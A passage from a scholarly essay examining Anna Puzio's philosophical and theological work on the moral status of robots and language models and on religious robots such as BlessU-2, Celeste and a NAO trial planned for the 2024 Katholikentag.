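On the properties approach, we would ask whether Aibo could feel anything. If it couldn't, as nearly everyone would assume, nobody wronged the robot dog by letting it break down. The owner's grief still counts, so someone who smashes an Aibo wrongs its owner. The funeral is for the owner's benefit, like a ceremony for a lost wedding ring.

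The relational approach of Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would start from the years in which the owner treated Aibo as a pet. The dog may deserve moral consideration because of that shared life, while an identical Aibo still in its box deserves none. This fits how people behave. It is less clear what the approach implies if the neighbours see only a toy, or if the owner dies first and nobody is left who sees the dog as a companion.

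On the eco-relational approach, we would look at what the owner and Aibo did together. Their play was a co-action, and the owner's habits changed along with it, so the breakdown ended an activity that neither could continue alone. We would also look at the rest of the house, including the company that stopped making parts and the materials in the broken machines. This describes the loss more fully and includes the company's decision, which the other two approaches can easily miss. But a defender of the properties approach could also criticise the company for hurting its customers. The eco-relational approach leaves unclear whether the dog itself had a claim to repair.

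### Personhood, language models and the moral circle

In 2025 Puzio extended this work to AI without a robot's body. *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model* argues for a relational account of agency based on New Materialism and Actor-Network Theory. In Actor-Network Theory, which is associated with the sociologist Bruno Latour, anything that affects what happens counts as an actor. A speed bump is an actor, for example, because drivers slow down for it. A language model easily qualifies in this sense because it changes what its users write and decide, whether or not it is conscious.

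The speed bump is also an example of agency without moral status, which concerns what others owe a thing rather than what it does. Nobody owes a speed bump anything. Puzio could therefore be right about the agency of language models even if they have no moral status.

Her chapter on personhood from the same year, listed by PhilPeople, deals with avatars, robots and language models that have a "persona". Puzio considers whether such technologies could be persons, or whether they could be part of our own personhood, for instance when a bot represents someone living or dead. The second possibility fits the eco-relational approach better. For example, a man who talks through a voice computer may regard it as part of himself without considering it a second person.

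*Dangerous gatekeeping* (2026) argues against a ranking of moral worth that puts humans at the top and some "higher" animals below them, and leaves AI out. A paper Puzio co-wrote, also on PhilPeople, responds to Jeff Sebo's book *The Moral Circle*. Sebo argues that we should consider beings that *might* matter, including some animals and AI systems, and not only those we are sure about. Puzio and her co-authors object that Sebo pays too little attention to the standpoint from which people widen the circle, since those who decide whom to include have already placed themselves at the centre.

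This is a reasonable suspicion, but Sebo's precaution has an advantage in the case of an AI system that can suffer and runs in a data centre where nobody ever talks to it. Sebo can say that the chance of suffering is a reason for care. On the relational approach of Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, the system has hardly any relationships that could give it standing. Puzio could reply that it is connected with engineers, power stations and the people whose writing trained it, but a spreadsheet in the same building has similar connections.

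In the eco-relational articles, Puzio argues that people define the concepts relevant to moral status so that only humans can fit them, and that studies of robot consciousness or autonomy are therefore bound to produce negative results. This is a reason to reconsider the concepts, but it leaves open whether robots or AI systems would have moral status under revised ones. Puzio does not claim anywhere in these articles that present systems have it.

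### How much of this comes from theology

Puzio uses few religious sources on this subject. In the article on the NAO robot, which describes plans to try out the small humanoid at a Catholic gathering, she says that the Bible offers many examples of relationships with animals and hybrid creatures, and that religion is therefore well suited to robotics. She adds that Catholic theology is particularly interested in relationships, and mentions the Aibo funerals. But she doesn't interpret any biblical passage there or derive a view of moral status from one.

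In the Book of Numbers, Balaam beats his donkey for refusing to pass an angel in the road that he can't see. When God lets the donkey speak, she asks what she has done to deserve the beatings and reminds him that he has ridden her all his life. A theologian could find two grounds for moral status in her complaint, since she appeals to their long relationship but also objects to being hit. Only the first would apply to a robot dog such as Aibo.

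Puzio bases her argument in *Not Relational Enough?* on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, and on research about animals. The article contains no argument from a Christian source, but it draws support from other religious ideas, such as Shinto-inspired views of robots as animated and the African idea of a "web of life". She says she favours New Materialism most, especially Karen Barad's view that relationships come first and determine what "human" or "robot" means, although she doesn't develop it in the article. Her later work on language models explicitly uses New Materialism and Actor-Network Theory. Across these writings, the argument about agency depends mostly on phenomenology and New Materialism, and it would still stand without the Christian references.

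The relational reading of the *imago Dei* may have drawn Puzio to relational ethics, but this is only an inference. Barth's account begins with God's relationship to human beings, while God plays no part in the eco-relational argument. Other scholars have brought theology and relational ethics into direct contact. In *Debate*, Gunkel and Wales (2021) discuss personhood and AI from opposing sides, Gunkel as a relational philosopher and Jordan Wales as a member of a department of philosophy and religion.

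Theology could help Puzio most with dignity. She criticises Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, arguing that dignity has to protect people regardless of how others see or relate to them, yet she also wants to understand human beings through their relations. If dignity came from God's relationship to each person, it would be relational without depending on other people's opinions. Puzio doesn't make this argument in the eco-relational articles. If she did, she would have to say whether God has such a relationship with robots too, and the question about the divine image would no longer look like a distraction.

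## Religious robots: the arguments and the trials

Puzio calls a robot religious because of how people use it, for instance to accompany prayer, give blessings or answer questions about faith, so the robot doesn't have to believe anything. When writing about religious robots, she mostly sets aside whether a robot could have a soul or moral status.

Puzio divides these robots into two groups. The first is made only for religious use. BlessU-2, which gives blessings in several languages, is a converted cash machine with arms and a face (Brand, Kutz and Winter, *Instrumente Gottes*, 2025). SanTO looks like a Catholic saint, recites sacred texts and keeps people company, especially older people. Celeste looks like an angel and prints out Bible verses. The second group consists of social robots that companies develop for places like hospitals, care homes and schools, and that are later given religious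 functions. It includes Pepper and NAO, two humanoid robots on general sale.

The difference matters ethically because people who walk up to BlessU-2 want a blessing, or at least to see what happens, while a patient who meets a social robot on a hospital ward hasn't asked for religion and may be an atheist or belong to another faith.

It is often unclear how much people use these machines. Puzio writes that Pepper serves at Buddhist funerals in Japan because it costs less than a human priest, but Brand and colleagues report only that exhibitors at a Japanese trade fair offered it for this purpose. Ruhr-Universität Bochum lists press reports on Celeste's visit there in March 2023, and according to one of them, care homes were already using the robot.

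### Candles, relics and robots

Puzio (2023), in *Robot Theology*, argues from a Catholic perspective that robots are "fundamentally plausible" in Christian practice because Christians already use many kinds of things as religious media or to represent the divine. Puzio gives examples in a longer article from the same month, *Robot, let us pray!* (Puzio 2023). Catholics use palm branches, relics, candles, bells and chalices, doves have a role in the Bible, and the Church can bless almost anything, even weapons. The article also appeared in print in 2025 and in Arabic as *لنُصلِّ أيها الروبوت!* (Puzio 2025).

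Nord, Ess and colleagues mention older precedents in *Robotics in Christian Religious Practice*: a sixteenth-century clockwork monk and a wooden crucifixion scene from around 1700 with moving figures. They also quote research on how the medieval Church used mechanical angels and fire-breathing devils to spread the faith by astonishing people. The makers hid the mechanism so that the figures would seem alive. This history supports Puzio's claim that such machines are nothing new in Christianity, but critics can also cite it as an early example of religious deception by machine.

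The argument from candles and relics works against anyone who rejects a robot simply because it is a thing, but it applies less well to a thing that talks. A candle can't give a mourner bad advice, and a printed Bible has the same words for every reader, but a robot with a language model composes an answer that nobody in the church has checked. Puzio recognizes this difficulty and asks how a robot differs from a book as a medium, but leaves the question for further research.

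She also expects Christians to distinguish between a robot that reads scripture aloud and one that takes part in the sacraments. Brand and colleagues note that Catholic canon law casts doubt on robot priests. So a Catholic could accept the comparison with candles and still refuse to let a robot hear confession. Puzio allows for this in *Robot Theology*, where she says that whether believers use such robots will depend on doctrines, ideas about life and the human being, and personal and cultural attitudes. She thinks the reasons for accepting them don't lie in the technology itself.

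### Can robots have religious functions?

In *Robot, let us pray!* Puzio asks first whether robots can have religious functions and then whether they should. She discusses four difficulties with the first question. Scholars don't agree on a definition of religion, so it is hard to say what makes a function religious. Believers might object to using a medium at all, though religions have always relied on texts, images and priests. They might also say that religion concerns only human beings and God, and Puzio answers this with the examples of the branches and relics. Finally, the robot has to work for the people who use it.

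Because of the problem of definition, Puzio looks at what people do with robots in particular religious settings. When she wrote the article, about twenty religious robots existed worldwide, and they gave blessings and answered visitors' questions in temples. She concludes that robots can perform some religious functions, though acceptance varies widely between religions.

With this approach, the answer was almost bound to be yes, since a loudspeaker that broadcasts a call to prayer has a religious function in the same sense. Puzio's fourth difficulty sets a more demanding standard, because she counts an interaction as successful only if users feel that the robot enriches their religious practice. To find out whether they do, researchers have to ask them rather than analyse the concept of religion.

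### Should they?

Puzio considers two objections in detail. One is that robots lack consciousness, feeling and free will, an argument that resembles the properties approach to moral status. Her best answer is that whether a robot needs these depends on the task. Reading a psalm aloud or broadcasting a service doesn't require a mind, while a deep conversation about faith might.

She adds that a robot's lack of a mind may even help, since people may tell it things they would be ashamed to tell a religious authority. Her example is again Project December, whose creator said that such private conversations are possible because no other human takes part. However, Puzio also counts robots' ability to store information for a long time as a strength. If a robot in a care home stores what a resident confesses, someone may be able to read it later, and the resident would lose the reason for speaking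 freely.

The other objection is that robots have no religious experience. A believer may want to talk to someone who has prayed and doubted, and a robot can only imitate this. Puzio replies that we can't be certain about other people's religious experiences either. If a friend says she met something divine in a dream, it's unclear how we would decide whether the experience was real. Puzio also suggests that simulated experience can have some value, for instance in therapy, and that robots have their own kind of experience through interacting with people.

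These replies are weaker than the one about tasks. We may not know what a friend's experience was like, but we have good reason to think she had one, because she is human, like us. Storing data and noticing details doesn't give a robot experience in the sense the believer cares about. Suppose a hospital chaplain tells a grieving father that she also lost a child and found it hard to pray afterwards. Her words help him partly because they are true. A robot could read him a psalm, but it couldn't truthfully tell him that story.

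#### The benefits

Puzio thinks religious robots could help by offering personal prayers, holding ceremonies in several languages and attracting people who no longer go to church. Developers built Xi'aner, a robot monk at a Chinese temple, to promote Buddhism. Puzio also thinks robots could help people who are kept at home by illness or disability take part. Someone who can't travel to a funeral could follow it by video, or use virtual reality and special equipment to touch religious objects and smell the incense.

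Most of these gains in access don't need a robot. A tablet can stream a funeral, and most of the other equipment is for virtual reality. Puzio herself warns that technology must not become a reason to offer sick or disabled people only second-class participation.

Puzio's main argument concerns hospitals. Seriously ill people ask about death, suffering and God, and some already ask Alexa about the meaning of life. As social robots spread in hospitals, patients will ask them too. Puzio asks whether designers should leave these robots atheistic or agnostic, or prepare them for religious needs. To show that robots can connect with patients, she cites Huggable, a robot teddy bear that accompanies children in hospital, and the researcher Kate Darling's account of an autistic child who began to talk with a robot after making little contact in years of therapy.

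Puzio is surely right that patients will ask. But designers have other choices besides an agnostic robot and a religious one. A robot could say that it isn't the right one to answer and offer to call the chaplain or an imam if the patient wants one. That may be enough on a ward with a chaplain. The case for a robot that prays is stronger in the middle of the night or in a care home that no priest visits. The cases of Huggable and the child in Darling's story don't settle the matter, since neither involved religion.

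Puzio also argues that robotics should take religion into account because it is part of human diversity. She cites a database figure that about 88 per cent of the world's population belonged to a religion in 2020. This is a good reason to ask religious people what they want from robots, but it doesn't show that they want religious robots. Puzio reports that the monotheistic religions, to which more than half of humanity belongs, are less open to such robots than Hinduism or Buddhism.

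#### The risks and the criteria

Puzio then asks how the usual topics of robot ethics, such as autonomy, responsibility, deception and discrimination, change when the robot is religious. Religious conversations touch on what matters most to people, so users may become attached to the robot quickly. Many religious practices also take place when people are vulnerable, such as during sickness and old age, or at turning points like a baptism or a bar mitzvah. A company that sold a prayer robot to lonely widows could use this attachment to sell them other things, and the widows might think the robot's advice came from their church.

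In the NAO article, Puzio also asks whether a robot's designed gender would affect which ceremonies it may perform, since the Catholic Church reserves many roles for men. If a parish let only a robot with a male voice lead a ceremony, it would be applying a rule about men and women to a machine that is neither. Designers can therefore build a church's existing exclusions into a robot without anyone deciding to do so.

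*Robot, let us pray!* ends with brief criteria for developing and deploying religious robots, which Puzio intends as guidelines for future research. Earlier, in discussing the benefits, she says that developers should prepare the religious content with experts in theology or religious studies, so that what the robot says about religious teachings is adequately informed. A hospital could check this before buying a robot. For a ward with patients of different religions, developers would need experts from several religions, who may disagree about what the robot should say.

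### Tretter's objection

Although Puzio is a Catholic theologian, she writes *Robot, let us pray!* mainly as a philosopher. She explains that theological and religious views on the subject are diverse and sometimes conflict. Tretter (2024), a theologian in Erlangen, objects to this approach in *When discussing the desirability of religious robots*, a short opinion piece in the same journal. Tretter argues that people who want to build religious robots should ask believers and theologians, just as they would ask doctors and patients about a surgical robot or soldiers about a military one.

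Tretter also notes that philosophers disagree as much as theologians do. Heidegger and the information philosopher Luciano Floridi would hardly agree about a praying robot. He accepts that philosophy can show whether there are compelling reasons against religious robots, such as manipulation or discrimination. But he argues that the absence of such reasons doesn't show that anyone should build the robots, and that only those who would pray with them can judge whether the benefits for their practice outweigh the concerns. Puzio concedes in the article that religious and theological insights need to complement her reflections, but Tretter wants theology to come first, with philosophy complementing it.

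Whether a blessing from BlessU-2 is worth anything depends on what a blessing is. A machine might be able to give one if God blesses and the speaker only passes the blessing on, but not if a blessing needs one believer to stand before another. A philosopher can set out these options, but a church has to choose between them on the basis of its own teaching.

The objection is weaker for social robots. Tretter considers the debate largely irrelevant to non-religious people because they are unlikely to meet a religious robot. That is plausible for SanTO but not for a hospital robot with added religious functions, which an atheist patient may meet every day. The military example has the same problem, since civilians also have a stake in which robots an army uses. Tretter also moves rather quickly from believers to their theologies, though a bishop's theological adviser and an 85-year-old parishioner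 may want quite different things from a prayer robot.

Some of Puzio's other work largely meets Tretter's demand. *Robot Theology*, which came out in the same month as the article he criticises, already approaches the subject from Catholic theology. In the later NAO article she tries to merge theology and philosophy, and says that further ethical work should build on individuals' experiences with religious robots, which responds well to the point about asking believers. But the theology in that article is mostly open questions, and she doesn't use any of them to decide what a robot may do. The article on death bots starts from Christian ethics, as Tretter would like, but deals with a different technology. According to the summary on PhilPeople, Puzio and Tretter jointly proposed four "red lines" for religious AI in 2025, stricter than baseline laws and ethical guidelines, to reduce risks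 such as manipulation, spiritual abuse and dependence.

### NAO in Erfurt

Puzio planned to try out a robot with believers at the 103rd Katholikentag, a large gathering of German Catholics, in Erfurt from 29 May to 2 June 2024. The organisers expected up to 20,000 people. Puzio belonged to the working group on digitisation and was to run workshops with a NAO on loan from the University of Twente. The robot is 58 centimetres tall and has cameras, microphones and touch sensors. Its battery lasts 60 to 90 minutes. Other digitisation workshops in the printed programme of the Katholikentag (2024) ran for 90 minutes, so the battery might not have lasted through a workshop of that length.

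Puzio wrote the article before the project began. She wanted to show the robot to people who were interested in robots but mostly had no experience with them, and to explore with them how it could be used. She asks whether religious people face different ethical questions about robots from non-religious people, how they react when a robot takes up religious themes, and whether anyone can have a religious experience with one. She calls the project a study, but the article doesn't specify which practices the NAO would perform or how she would record people's reactions. It also includes no plan for a non-religious group, which she would need in order to answer the first question.

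None of the later publications on Puzio's PhilPeople list reports results from these workshops. The magazine Publik-Forum summarises a report by Judith Bauer on robots in church and AI in the military at the Katholikentag. According to the summary, visitors were curious about the new technologies despite connection problems. It mentions neither Puzio nor the NAO, so this can't be counted as a result of the workshops.

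The NAO had been used for religion before Erfurt, although Puzio notes that a 2020 review of the robot's uses mentions no religious ones. *Zum Einsatz sozialer Roboter im Religionsunterricht* describes two versions designed to support Islamic religious teaching. One, based on an Iranian textbook, teaches pupils the daily prayer, and the other tells them the story of the prophet Ebrahim and Nimrod. These robots teach children about a practice, which is a more modest task than leading adults in prayer.

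### The guestbook in Wittenberg

BlessU-2 is an example of what such a trial could produce. The Protestant Church in Hesse and Nassau exhibited the robot in Wittenberg in 2017, for the 500th anniversary of the Reformation, and more than 10,000 people encountered it. According to Nord and colleagues, the researchers put out a guestbook instead of asking preset questions, and analysed the handwritten comments of 1,923 visitors. Of these, 51 per cent were positive, 29 per cent neutral and 20 per cent negative.

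One visitor called the robot an original idea and felt "genuinely" blessed. Another saw blessings by app as just one more opportunity for loneliness. The researchers were less interested in whether people liked the robot than in what they thought a blessing needs. The open guestbook worked well for this because visitors could choose what to write about, whereas a questionnaire would have set the topics in advance.

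The percentages are harder to interpret. Fewer than one in five visitors wrote anything, and those who did may have felt more strongly than the rest. Sorting comments into positive and neutral also hides much of what people thought. In one comment that Nord and colleagues give as an example of neutral, the writer believes in personal blessing, which only a human being can pass on. This implies that the robot can't bless anyone. So the 51 per cent shows that many people enjoyed or welcomed the encounter, but not that half of them would accept a robot's blessing in church.

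In a second study the researchers varied the robot's appearance, behaviour and functions. People's ratings of their emotions and of the robot hardly changed, but in interviews they strongly preferred particular features. This is encouraging for Puzio's plan, since a workshop is mostly conversation and might bring out reactions that rating scales miss.

### From churchgoers to patients

Workshops like those planned for Erfurt could show which tasks Catholics with an interest in the subject would give a robot and which they would not. A participant who is happy to hear the NAO read a psalm may object when it raises its hand to bless her, and she can explain why. Such sessions can also reveal faults in the robot. When the prayer robot Celeste was brought to Bochum, the diocese of Essen reported in its headline that the robot had no reply to "sin".

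Workshop trials can't tell us much about patients, because people who attend a workshop are well enough to travel, have chosen to come and can leave. A patient in pain may find the same robot comforting, or may feel unable to send it away. To find out, researchers would have to work on wards, with the patients' consent, and compare the robot with a visit from a chaplain and with a recording of the same prayer. Without these comparisons, they couldn't tell whether the robot helped or just the prayer.

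The participants would also be mostly Catholics at a festival in Germany, so their reactions wouldn't show how Muslims in Iran or Buddhists in Japan respond. Puzio's own account of the differences between religions is a reason not to generalise from them. Even among German Christians, guestbook comments from a Protestant exhibition may not predict what Catholics think about a robot that comes close to a sacrament.

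Most people are curious about a small talking robot when they first meet it, but the curiosity may be gone by the third week. Researchers could better study lasting use in the care homes that reportedly use Celeste. They could return after six months to see whether residents still pray with it and whether the priest still comes as often as before.
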